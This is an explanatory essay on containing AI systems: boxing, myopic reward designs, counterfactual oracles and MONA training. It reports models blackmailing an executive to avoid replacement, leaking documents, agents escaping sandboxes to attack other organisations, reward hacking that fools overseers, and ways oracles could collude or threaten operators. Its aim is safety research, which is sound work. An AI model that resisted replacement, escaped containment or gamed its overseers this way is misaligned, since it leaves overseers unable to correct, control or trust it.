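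GPT-4o had talked to these people warmly and often told them what they wanted to hear, which its training had encouraged. There is no evidence that it organized the campaigns or acted to prolong its own use. The users decided to protest, and OpenAI decided that keeping its customers happy was worth the expense of running an old model, so GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for about six more months. A model with a drive to protect itself would have sought the same result, but the episode can be explained without such a drive. In the second campaign, a small group of devoted users could not keep the model available once OpenAI had decided to retire it.

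### Systems too useful to isolate

Operators may connect an isolated system simply because it would be more useful that way, even if it hasn't persuaded them and they aren't attached to it. Suppose a competitor of the drug company in the earlier example connects the same kind of system directly to an automated laboratory and runs ten experiments in the time the first company needs for one. The first company's managers now have a good reason to connect their own system. It hasn't asked them for anything, and they are right about what it could do for them. Staff who refuse every suspicious request could not prevent this, because their own managers would make the decision.

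Kaj Sotala, who has written about controlling advanced AI, takes isolation more seriously than many of its critics do. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) lists confinement and oracles among the most promising medium-term measures. In an online discussion, Sotala accepted that strict boxing would contain an advanced system if everyone used it, but he doubted that everyone would, because owners have so much to gain from giving their systems more freedom.

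Sotala's examples are from fields in which speed matters. Trading programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, so a firm that made a person approve every trade would lose to firms that didn't. Some missile-defense systems already give their human operators only seconds to accept or override a decision. Sotala also mentions that someone who is dying, or whose country is losing a war, might sensibly release a potentially dangerous system if it offered the only chance of survival.

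The condition that everyone must use isolation is hard to meet. If ten companies each have a 90% chance of keeping their systems isolated and decide independently, the chance that all ten do so is about 35%. Competition makes this worse, since each company that connects its system puts more pressure on the others to connect theirs.

This kind of pressure also affects developers who intend to keep their systems isolated. OpenAI could have closed the opening its agents exploited in July 2026, but only by making their sandboxes less useful. Similarly, owners have less reason to pay for an oracle limited to one-word answers than for one that writes reports.

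A serious accident gives companies a reason to isolate their AI systems more strictly, as OpenAI began to do after its agents attacked Hugging Face. A law requiring every company to do this would remove most of the competitive advantage of connecting systems to the outside world, and Sotala and Yampolskiy count regulation among the promising measures. Such a law would have to cover foreign competitors and armies too, and it would do little to restrain someone with nothing left to lose.

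## Designs that make outside influence worthless to the system

Careful operators and narrow channels make outside resources harder to get, but no less useful to the system. A few designs are instead built on the assumption that operators will read the system's answers, believe them and act on them. These designs set the system's reward so that nothing the operators do in the outside world can raise it, which leaves the system nothing to gain by influencing what they do there.

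### Boxed Myopic AI

The most fully worked-out design of this kind is Boxed Myopic AI, which Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter proposed in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) and extended in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021). They present it as an exception to Omohundro's thesis because it could be highly capable and still have no reason to seek power outside its room.

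In one design, the computer sits in a room with one door and has no connection to anything outside. An operator goes in, the door locks, and an episode begins. The system prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator can press a button to leave at any time, but the episode ends before the door opens, and the system gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step. Each episode also has a time limit.

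A program could give rewards for simple tasks, but judging an argument or a research plan takes a person. Cohen and colleagues include an operator for this reason, and don't count the operator's presence as a safety measure.

The system chooses the actions that it expects to bring the most reward before the episode ends. If episode i has m steps, numbered from 0 to m − 1, then at step j the system maximizes

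V = E[r(i, j) + r(i, j + 1) + … + r(i, m − 1)]

where r(i, j) is the reward at step j of episode i, and E is the expected value given everything that has happened so far. The sum stops at the end of episode i. A system with this objective would not give up a hundredth of a point now for a perfect score in every later episode.

Suppose the system persuades the operator to buy it a data center. The operator has to leave the room to do this, and by then the episode is over and all its rewards are fixed. Cohen and colleagues show this in a causal influence diagram, whose arrows form two chains:

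- **Before the door opens:** action → state of the room → reward for this episode
- **After the door opens:** state of the room → outside world → state of the room in the next episode → reward for the next episode

The system's actions can affect the outside world, which can affect rewards, but only rewards the system doesn't count. The equivalent in the Bit Universe would be outside energy that arrives only after the final score is calculated.

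Isolation still matters because outside help could raise the system's reward if it arrived before the episode ended. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face could reach the internet while working on their task, so caring only about that task would not have stopped them.

The design also has to produce a useful system. A second person, the mentor, sometimes chooses the actions for a whole episode, and the system learns from watching. The system is more likely to ask for such an episode when it expects to learn more from it. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of asking for the mentor falls toward zero, and that the system eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. They expect the system to do far better than the mentor but don't prove it.

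### What the system has to believe

The diagram describes the system's real situation, but the system acts on a model of the world that it has to learn. If it wrongly believed that an operator could raise its current reward from outside, it would have a reason to influence that operator. Cohen and colleagues therefore want the system to believe that outside power is useless to it.

Experience should correct most of the system's false beliefs, but it can't settle what "reward" refers to. The operator types in a reward and the computer stores it in memory, where somebody could later alter it. The system might consider tricking the operator into starting a process outside that eventually changes the stored number. This plan is pointless if "reward" means the number the operator typed, but it might bring the maximum reward if "reward" means the number in memory. As long as nobody has tampered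 with the memory, the two numbers have always been the same, so both interpretations fit everything the system has seen.

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to make the system favor the first interpretation from the start. The system considers every model of the world that a computer could run, and gives each a starting weight that it later adjusts according to how well the model predicts. Each model has a limited memory for use during episodes and an unlimited memory for use between them. Leaving out a factor for the complexity of the model's program, the starting weight is proportional to

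β^(memory the model needs during an episode)

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. The more memory a model needs during an episode, the less weight it gets.

Limiting memory during the episode favors the right models because each model has to output its predicted rewards during the episode. A model that predicts the number the operator types can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens, then compute what happened there with unlimited memory. A model that predicts the number stored after some later tampering must compute the outside events within the limited memory before it can output the reward.

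For example, suppose two models fit the system's experience equally well, but one needs 20 more cells of memory. The larger model gets about a millionth of the other's weight if β is 1/2, and 10^−20 of it if β is 1/10. More experience won't change the ratio unless the two models start to make different predictions.

### What the theorem establishes

Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if, roughly, the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on any outside events that the system's actions in that episode caused. If a system plans with a benign model, gaining outside power doesn't raise the reward it predicts.

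The proof relies on the Space Requirements Assumption, under which any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model of the real situation. The idea is that modeling the room and the outside world together takes more memory than modeling the room alone.

Their Eventual Benignity theorem then says that, after some episode, every model the system plans with will be benign. The probability of this approaches 1 as the designers make β smaller. The proof combines three facts:

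1. The model that the system plans with eventually becomes as accurate as required about the results of the system's own behavior.
2. By the assumption, a model that accurate needs more memory than the true model if it isn't benign.
3. With a small enough β, the system will probably stop using models that need more memory than the true one.

A model that isn't benign would eventually have to break one of these, so the system stops using such models.

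The theorem doesn't specify how many episodes this takes or how small β has to be, and it assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer running the algorithm. A smaller β also weakens Cohen and colleagues' guarantee about how soon the system can do without its mentor, because it lowers the starting weight of the true model along with the others.

The argument for the period before the theorem applies is only informal. It holds that the system can learn very early that it gets no more reward once the door opens, especially if the mentor demonstrates this, but would need to know much more to make an elaborate plan involving an outside world it has never observed directly. This seems plausible for a system that starts from nothing, but it is less reassuring for a language model, which has been trained on a great deal of text about the outside world before its first episode.

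The evidence for the assumption is thin, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. They looked at a public leaderboard of programs that had learned to play simple games and control simulated robots. For each of ten tasks, they took the smallest neural network that performed above the median. Networks for tasks with two to four variables were 8 to 24 units wide, while those for the two tasks with 24 variables were 400 and 1,600 units wide. Larger environments seem to need more memory. But the assumption is about one room compared with the same room plus its surroundings, and they found no data on that.

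Nobody can run the algorithm, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside an enormous number of alternatives. Cohen and colleagues compare it to minimax, a theoretical method for perfect play in games like chess, which was impractical but came before the programs that play well today. The theorem is therefore best read as a proof that, given the assumption, a highly capable system can be indifferent to outside power. It doesn't show that a trained neural network in a locked room would be indifferent.

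### Deception inside the room

Boxed Myopic AI gains nothing from influencing the outside world, but like any system rewarded by an operator, it can gain by deceiving the operator in the room.

Cohen and colleagues don't consider faulty solutions dangerous, because operators can learn from their mistakes. If a solution is faulty, a team can go back into the room and ask the system for the best argument against the next proposal. They also suggest having two systems debate in the room, with both losing if the door opens early. Systems that can gain power outside the room could try to win a debate by interfering with its rules, and the locked room is meant to remove that option.

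Deception is not entirely harmless here. If the drug company from the earlier example put its system in such a room, the chemist would have to score each formula without making the compound. The system would then have an incentive to propose molecules that look good to a chemist, and one of them might be poisonous. The company's usual safety tests would probably catch the problem, because the system wouldn't be trying to poison anyone. They would be less reliable against a system that gained something from getting past them.

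The system might also threaten to cause harm outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues take this more seriously, but doubt the threat would be credible. The system can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, so it can't carry out the threat if the operator ignores everything it said. This works only if the operator discards the whole episode's output, including advice that seems harmless.

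### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke remove the operator from the scoring. An oracle that shut down before anyone read its answer would have no reason to manipulate its readers, but also no reason to help them. Their counterfactual oracle solves this by earning reward only for answers that nobody reads.

After the oracle answers, a random event determines whether people will see the answer. Usually they will, but only after the oracle has received a reward of 0 and shut down. Occasionally, the answer stays hidden forever, and an automated program later compares it with what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If the chance of hiding an answer is 1%, about ten of every 1,000 answers are scored for accuracy, and people read the rest.

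The oracle has to answer before it has any information about whether anyone will read the answer. An answer designed to manipulate people gains nothing in the 990 cases, where the reward is 0 whatever they do, or in the other ten, where it has no readers. An accurate answer does earn a reward in those ten, so the best policy is to answer every question as if it were one of them.

In symbols, the reward is

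R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity the oracle has to predict, and o is its answer. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle gets the best expected score by giving its honest expectation. One such rule is −(F − o)², the negative of the squared error. For example, if F is equally likely to be 4 or 8, an answer of 6 has an expected score of −4, while an answer of 8 has an expected score of −8.

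### Predictions that come true because people believe them

This design also deals with self-fulfilling predictions. If a respected oracle predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. An oracle whose accuracy is scored after people have read its answer can then earn full reward for a prediction that caused the failure. It may prefer that prediction if a failing bank is easier to forecast than a healthy one.

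Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the effect with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, a company earned its normal profit. If people saw it, investors and customers reacted, and the company earned 70% of its normal profit plus 60% of the predicted profit.

Suppose a company normally earns a profit of 6, but earns 4.2 plus 0.6 times the oracle's prediction when people read it. The counterfactual oracle learns to predict 6, because that is the profit when its prediction stays hidden. When people read that prediction, the company earns 4.2 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. An oracle rewarded for being right in public would have to predict 10.5, the number that comes true once it is announced, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

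| | Prediction | Profit after people read it |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | 6 | 7.8 |
| Oracle with reward for public accuracy | 10.5 | 10.5 |

The counterfactual oracle correctly describes what would have happened without its prediction, though not what will actually happen. The other oracle's prediction is right only because it changed the company's profit. In the experiment, the counterfactual oracle's error fell to zero for hidden predictions, but not for the ones people read.

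This design has several drawbacks for operators. They never see the hidden answers, and the oracle learns only from those. If 1% of answers stay hidden, an oracle that needs 500 scored answers to learn a task would have to answer about 50,000 questions.

A program must also be able to score the answers without help. To ask whether a medical treatment works, operators must be willing to test the treatment when they never see the oracle's answer. The scoring program must be immune to manipulation, or the oracle will have an incentive to attack it.

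A less obvious rule is that nobody may ask a second oracle the same question after the first one's answer has been erased. If the first oracle expects this, it will predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer, which brings back the influence the design was supposed to remove. This kind of oracle is also poorly suited to giving advice, because its answers describe a world in which nobody acted on them.

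### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle takes almost the opposite approach. People always read its answer, and its reward can depend on what they do next, but it can only choose from a list that the operators have approved. It can't give an answer that would lead to its release unless the operators have approved one.

For example, operators might list ten companies and ask which one's shares will do best over the next week. The oracle gets 1 point if it picks the best performer, 0 if it picks the worst, and evenly spaced amounts in between. For vaguer questions, such as which research project is most promising, operators could fund the oracle's pick along with one chosen at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its pick turns out.

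Here the oracle's answer can still affect its reward by changing the outside world. If investors buy shares in whichever company the oracle names, it can pick the one whose share price will respond most to their buying. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

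The design does change how far ahead the oracle looks. Its reward has to depend on only one answer, so that it has no reason to spread a dangerous message over several. Splitting a question between several oracles creates the same danger. Suppose operators consider any message of up to five bits safe, but want to choose among 1,024 options, which takes ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. If neither gets its reward until both have answered, each can supply half of a dangerous message, and both gain if it works. Scoring the first oracle before asking the second removes this incentive, but operators can do that only if they can check half an answer on its own.

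### Approving one step at a time

Researchers at Google DeepMind have turned the idea of myopia into a training method for existing models, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use it against reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want.

Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if it leads to high rewards later, even if nobody understands why it does. MONA looks only at the current step:

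- **Ordinary training** favors actions with a high value of: immediate reward + expected later rewards
- **MONA** favors actions with a high value of: immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's judgment of how useful the step is likely to be. The overseer can be a person or a model standing in for one. A step that prepares for something later can still earn reward, but only if the overseer recognizes how it will help.

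Unlike Boxed Myopic AI, MONA doesn't need a sealed room, so it deals with outside resources differently. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money through a computer and discovers it can do so by emailing ransomware. If a scanner catches the malicious code, ordinary training may teach the agent to compress the code to get past the scanner. Under MONA, the agent gets no extra reward for compressing the code, because compression doesn't look any more useful to the overseer. This holds even if the overseer has never thought about compression.

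Farquhar and colleagues also prove that, within a causal influence diagram of MONA, the agent has an incentive to control the present state, the immediate reward and the approval, but nothing at any later step. It still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the current step. The flattery that OpenAI removed from GPT-4o is a problem of this kind, and they say that MONA can't solve it.

They tested the method in three settings, each of which gave the system a chance to cheat over several steps.

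| Task | What ordinary training produced | What MONA produced |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Tests so easy that bad code passed them | Better tests and better code |
| Summarize a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Summaries that secretly conveyed nationality | Decisions that didn't depend on nationality |
| Push one block into a hole while a camera watches | Blocking the camera and pushing in two blocks | Pushing in one block |

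The first two tasks used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the third was a simple grid world. In the programming task, ordinary training led to higher measured rewards, but separate tests showed that the code was worse. MONA used the same reward for each step and did better on those tests. To leave room for improvement, the researchers first told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, so the setting was somewhat artificial.

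The loan task shows how hard such cheating can be to spot. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, but the ordinary model almost never triggered it. Instead, the model described the same finances favorably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the ordinary model's decisions got much worse, while the MONA model's stayed about the same.

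### How much depends on the overseer

In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), a podcast interview with one of MONA's developers, Daniel Filan asks why the myopic model didn't write easy tests too. The reward for the first step was supposed to measure only whether the tests were correct, and an easy test can be correct. Lindner thinks the model that scored the tests probably also gave slightly higher scores to thorough ones. The team didn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

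Myopic training only removes the extra reward for setting up a later trick. If the setup looks exactly as good to the overseer as honest work, nothing in the training pushes the system away from it. Lindner answers that the setup will usually look at least a little odd, and that even a small difference in approval is enough to steer the system away from it.

In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also found that the cheating returned when they replaced the overseer's judgment with a test of results. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model and measured how good the copy's decision was. The model in training soon learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, because the copy responded to it. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a step seems good to the overseer, not on its results.

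A prediction market could have the same effect without anyone observing the results. If traders notice that a summary contains hidden information, they will predict a high reward, and the overseer will approve the summary without knowing why it scores well. So delegating approval to a better predictor than the overseer isn't always safer. In the drug company's case, a chemist who approves a formula because the chemistry makes sense gives the system less to exploit than one who approves it because a forecasting program predicts good sales.

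In a March 2026 follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath tried to replace the ideal overseer in the camera task with one that a developer could build. Heath trained simple programs on examples to estimate how likely each action was to lead to good behavior and how likely it was to lead to cheating, then used the difference between the two estimates as approval.

| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
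|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the Google DeepMind team released. The third comes from Heath's own, much smaller experiments. The best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath ran most versions only once. As Heath points out, a system that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the 0% in the last row is weak evidence of safety. The 11.9% is also weak evidence that learned approval makes systems useless, because longer training might have raised it, though it might also have brought the cheating back.

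### What myopia costs

A system that ignores the future loses some of the most useful feedback. With Boxed Myopic AI, the drug company can test a compound after the episode and type the results in at the start of the next one. The system can learn chemistry from these results, and the chemist will become a better judge of compounds. But the company can't reward the system for proposing a compound that worked, because that episode is over.

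A system trained with MONA doesn't learn excellent strategies that nobody can recognize as excellent in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later considered it brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so a program trained with MONA would probably not have learned it.

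Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thinks the example overstates how much performance is lost by training on approval. Lee thought about the move for a long time rather than dismissing it, and the commentators also seemed to see some sense in it. Filan proposes training a Go program with approval from a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpasses that amateur. Nobody seems to have done this yet, though it would measure a loss that people now mostly guess at.

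Such a program may well surpass its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each possible step, an agent trained with MONA earns at least as much reward as the expert. The agent can do better because it can compare all the available steps, while the expert might overlook the best one. Lindner makes the same point about research, where he finds it much easier to recognize a good proposal than to come up with one. He thinks MONA could produce systems well beyond human level at such work, though perhaps less capable than those ordinary training could produce with a perfect reward.

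Lengthening the horizon recovers some of the lost ability. In the camera task, agents that planned further ahead coped better with poor approval, but beyond a certain point they started blocking the camera. Agents with horizons in a middle range did the task properly. Designers of a real system would have to find that range without being able to see all the cheating. They would also have to choose steps small enough to judge and too small to do serious harm on their own, which is hard for agents that work for hours between human checks.

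Because of these drawbacks, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They recommended it for later systems whose strategies people can't follow, and for cases where even a low rate of hidden failures would be unacceptable. A developer who waits for clear evidence that MONA is needed may adopt it too late, because these failures are hard to detect.

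### Whether myopic training produces a myopic system

Boxed Myopic AI is myopic by definition, because its objective excludes later episodes. Developers don't build today's systems that way. They train a neural network, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned reward but doesn't specify what the network will aim for.

Short-horizon training can easily produce behavior that extends over longer periods. Farquhar and colleagues note that language models write coherent paragraphs even though they first learn to predict one word or part of a word at a time. MONA deliberately uses this effect, since the overseer's approval is supposed to teach the system to take steps that pay off later. A system trained this way may well plan ahead, but the hope is that it will follow only plans an overseer would understand.

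The researcher Richard Ngo objected in 2020 that approval can reward bad long-term plans too. Filan retells one of Ngo's examples, in which an AI system writes the first paragraph of a book. The overseer imagines the finished book, expects it to sell well, and approves, without realizing that it will be propaganda for AI. The overseer has then rewarded the system for the first step of a harmful plan, even though no later step affects that reward.

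Lindner agrees that a system following such a plan could do well under myopic training, but he doubts that training would produce one, because the system would have to stumble on a first step that both looks good and sets up the trick. Filan suggests that the danger is greatest when the overseer knows enough to foresee the good result but not how the system would bring it about. An overseer who couldn't foresee the result wouldn't reward the first step, and one who understood the method would reject it. The dangerous case might occur if the system proposed handing a task to a company or program whose workings nobody had examined.

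Lindner's argument applies best to a system that starts without long-term aims, but training rarely begins with such a system. A developer may already have given the model a lasting character, or trained it on long tasks with the reward at the end. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a character of its own might pursue reward hacks that MONA never encouraged. Their experiments measured whether models learned particular tricks in the settings where they trained, but didn't test whether a model that had learned no tricks would ignore a chance to gain something later in a new setting.

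## Whether removing the opportunity removes the motive

A trained network can carry its habits into situations its training never covered, which raises a doubt about isolation as well as about myopic training. The claim that isolation removes the drive to acquire resources treats that drive as an incentive, which depends on the system's situation. Critics who say that removing the opportunity leaves the motive in place treat it as a disposition, which the system keeps when its situation changes.

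### Incentives and dispositions

Thorstad mentions a simple case of a learned disposition. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it also developed the goal of collecting keys. Keys were a resource in Omohundro's sense, because the agent needed them to open chests. In a setting with plenty of keys, the agent no longer had an incentive to keep collecting them, because surplus keys earned no points. It still collected them and ignored the chests.

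This agent would collect nothing in an empty room. If a drive is an incentive, the isolation claim is true, since nothing the agent did in the room could gain it a key. If a drive is a disposition, the claim is false, since the agent would start collecting again once it got out. People who hold these two views agree about everything the agent would do and disagree only about what "drive" means.

The motive can also return in a system with no fixed habit. For example, the sealed agent in the Bit Universe would take what it needed as soon as somebody opened the outside region.

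| What the system is like | While isolated | After someone connects it |
|---|---|---|
| It calculates what would serve its goal | It has no reason to seek outside resources | It has a reason again |
| It has a learned habit of gathering resources | It finds nothing outside to gather | It may gather resources even if they don't help |
| It has no tendency to gather resources | It doesn't seek them | It doesn't seek them |

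Isolation suspends the drive in the first two systems and doesn't affect the third, which never had one. Because the drive is only suspended, it matters whether isolation is permanent. Companies often isolate a system to test it before release, and they may later decide that it would be more useful with a connection.

### What quiet behavior in isolation can show

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new system has a tendency to gather outside resources. A system with this tendency would act on it in 5% of tasks once connected, but never in isolation, where it has nothing to gather. The company runs 1,000 tasks in isolation and sees no attempt to gather resources. The result would have been the same with or without the tendency, so the chance is still 10%.

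Suppose the company instead runs 100 tasks with a connection. A system with the tendency would have only about a 0.6% chance (0.95 to the 100th power) of completing them all without incident. If there are no incidents, the probability that the system has the tendency falls from 10% to about 0.07%. The company therefore learns far more from 100 connected tasks than from 1,000 isolated ones.

Real cases probably fall in between, because a system with the tendency might occasionally test its enclosure. If it did so in one isolated task in 1,000, and each task were an independent trial, then 1,000 tasks without a test would reduce the chance that the system has the tendency from 10% to about 4%. But a system that understands its enclosure well enough to know that testing it is pointless could complete all 1,000 tasks without trying.

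Connecting an isolated system could show whether it still has a motive to acquire resources, but would also create the risk that operators isolated it to avoid. They can instead give it a simulated connection, with fake email accounts, budgets and websites. Much of the evidence about current models comes from experiments of this kind, and its value depends partly on whether the models can tell that the connection is fake.

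### Whether there is a motive to remove

Some writers doubt that AI systems would have these drives even without isolation. Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people often run together:

- **Goal Realization:** things like power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue these things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would pursue them to a degree that, if successful, would permanently disempower humanity.

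Bostrom argues that because some resources would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, many agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad rejects this inference with the counterexample that money from a bank robbery would help him achieve his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank. The claim that agents will seek extreme power is stronger still, since many people want a salary and very few want to rule the world.

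The objection is stronger against predictions of catastrophe than against the claim that a motive exists. Thorstad admits that he sometimes compromises his scruples, so his other values outweigh the motive without removing it. If an isolated system were like him in this way, it would still have the motive, and once connected it might act on it if the harm to others seemed small enough.

Thorstad also considers the reply that developers will give AI systems the wrong goals by accident. He accepts that this will happen to some degree, but argues that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would threaten nobody. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined such a case, in which a system is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumors so that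 it can run more trials. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He takes this kind of understanding as a reason to think that language models are much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal.

This is the weakest part of his argument. The answer shows that GPT-4o could explain what was wrong with a plan, but people who can explain why theft is wrong sometimes steal. In one of Anthropic's simulations, described below, GPT-4o blackmailed an executive in 15% of runs. He is more convincing on the general point that nobody can predict how an agent will behave from the usefulness of power without knowing something about how its developers trained it.

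Armstrong and Sotala, two of the writers on confinement discussed earlier, had made a similar distinction in *AI prediction case study 5*, written with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on technological risk. The paper divides Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that an AI system of a generic design could end up with the drives, and a strong claim, that it very likely would. The three writers consider the weak claim almost certainly true, because each step in Omohundro's story makes the system better at its goal.

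The strong claim requires further assumptions, and one way to look for them is to treat humans as possible counterexamples. Many people turn down powerful careers or make no effort to become more rational. For the strong claim to hold, either most AI systems must have different motives from these people, or the people must be such that they would develop the drives too if they became superintelligent. A commenter objected to another example, people who give up some mental ability for pleasure. The commenter argued that these people are trading a means for an end, like someone who spends savings on a holiday, and that instrumental reasoning recommends such trades.

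Another assumption concerns the theorem that an agent can lose resources for nothing unless it acts as if it maximizes a utility function. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh reply that an agent that doesn't act this way may lose very little in practice, and that it may expect becoming a strict maximizer to destroy values it can't yet put into words.

The weak claim is enough to make isolation a reasonable precaution with a system that nobody understands well. Only the strong claim would justify assuming that isolation is holding back a drive to acquire resources in a particular system that shows no sign of one.

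### Drexler's objection and Carlsmith's reply

In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that people expect such drives because every intelligence they have met evolved. Animals that failed to survive left no descendants, so the need to survive shaped everything about animal minds. Developers, by contrast, adjust a model's parameters to reduce its errors on tasks, and the system's own survival plays no part in the adjustment. Drexler compares AI systems to domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasing, often making them less fit for the wild. He expects AI systems, by default, to apply their intelligence when given a task, without having aims of their own.

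He also points out that Bostrom's thesis applies to systems that act on final goals, but a system can reason about a goal without acting on it. For example, a system can learn to win a game without learning to want to play it.

Drexler allows for exceptions. Language models learn from text about people who want to survive and gain power, and they can reproduce these patterns when the context brings them out. Reinforcement learning and commercial pressure can also produce goal-directed systems. He considers these risks more manageable than built-in drives because they come from design choices that developers can change.

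For isolation, these exceptions matter more than the rule. Disconnecting a model from a network doesn't change its parameters, which contain whatever patterns it learned in training.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has given one of the best-known defenses of the argument that AI systems will seek power. As Thorstad restates it, Carlsmith argues that by 2070:

1. it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents;
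2. people will have strong incentives to build them;
3. agents with the right goals will be much harder to build than agents with the wrong goals that still look attractive to use;
4. some of the agents with the wrong goals will seek power over humans in high-impact ways;
5. this will grow into the complete disempowerment of humanity;
6. that will be an existential catastrophe.

The second step counters much of what Drexler says about defaults. Even if training for accuracy doesn't produce goal-directed agents, developers may build them deliberately, because customers want systems that can finish long tasks alone. Developers have already built such agents. The Claude models that got into other organizations' systems during security tests had been working without human help for 10 to 34 hours.

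Carlsmith's fourth step requires only that some systems seek power, not that nearly all of them do. But each step could fail, and Thorstad's doubts about how badly goals will go wrong apply to the third and fourth. The isolation claim could still hold if any of these steps failed. If no system wants power over humans, an isolated one doesn't either, but isolation isn't the reason.

### Models facing replacement

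In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic had 16 models from several developers manage email for a fictional company. In the main scenario, the model had instructions to promote American interests. The emails showed that the company was adopting a more global outlook, and that an executive would replace the model that day with one that shared the new aims. Other emails showed that the executive was having an affair. The researchers wrote the scenario to suggest that blackmail was the only way to stop the replacement.

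In a second version, the model had no assigned goal, and according to the emails, its replacement had exactly the same priorities and performed better. The table shows how often some of the models used blackmail in 100 runs of each version.

| Model | Conflicting goal and replacement | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
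| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% |

As P1 predicts, GPT-4.1 protected itself when replacement threatened a goal and stopped when no goal was at stake. But Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed the executive in most runs even though its replacement would have continued the same work, so protecting its assigned goal can't explain the blackmail. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the cause was a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests, or suspicion of what the emails said. Some models distrusted the description of the new system, and some wrote that self-preservation was critical.

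When the models faced neither a threat nor a conflict, none of them blackmailed anyone. In a related scenario without any threat of replacement, Claude Opus 4 leaked secret documents under each of eight goals, including pairs of opposites, at rates from 2% to 84%. Different goals can therefore lead to the same harmful act, as instrumental convergence suggests, but not equally often.

These percentages don't estimate how often models would do this in actual workplaces. Anthropic had repeatedly revised the prompts to get more harmful behavior from two of its own models, and the emails placed the affair artificially close to the shutdown. When Anthropic published the study, it had seen no such behavior in real use.

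In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) later attributed the blackmail mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tool use. When the model had to act as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In a similar test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on new stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the misbehavior, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. These findings fit Drexler's suggestion that models imitate motives described in their training text.

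Kutasov and colleagues also found that removing the behavior from one test is easier than removing the tendency. After training on scenarios like the blackmail test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved on the test at a rate near zero. But in very different situations, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, whose training put more emphasis on the reasons for behaving well. In smaller experiments, training on examples of a model refusing temptation cut misbehavior only from 22% to 15%, while examples that included good ethical reasoning cut it to about 3%. This training changes the model itself, so its effect could last after the isolation ends.

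### Benchmarks of instrumental behavior

InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark, has 76 tasks about behavior such as a model evading shutdown, running copies of itself and hiding unwanted conduct. Another model judges whether each answer expresses that kind of reasoning. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the tasks to 16 versions of the small open model OLMo-3-7B-Think that its developers had saved at successive points in its later training.

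The model used instrumental reasoning in 25% of its answers after learning from example answers, and in 38% after training on people's preferences between pairs of answers. The share rose to 46% early in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, then fell to 12% by the end. The tasks were the same each time, so the changes must have come from the model. They are also evidence against the simple expectation that more reinforcement learning produces stronger drives.

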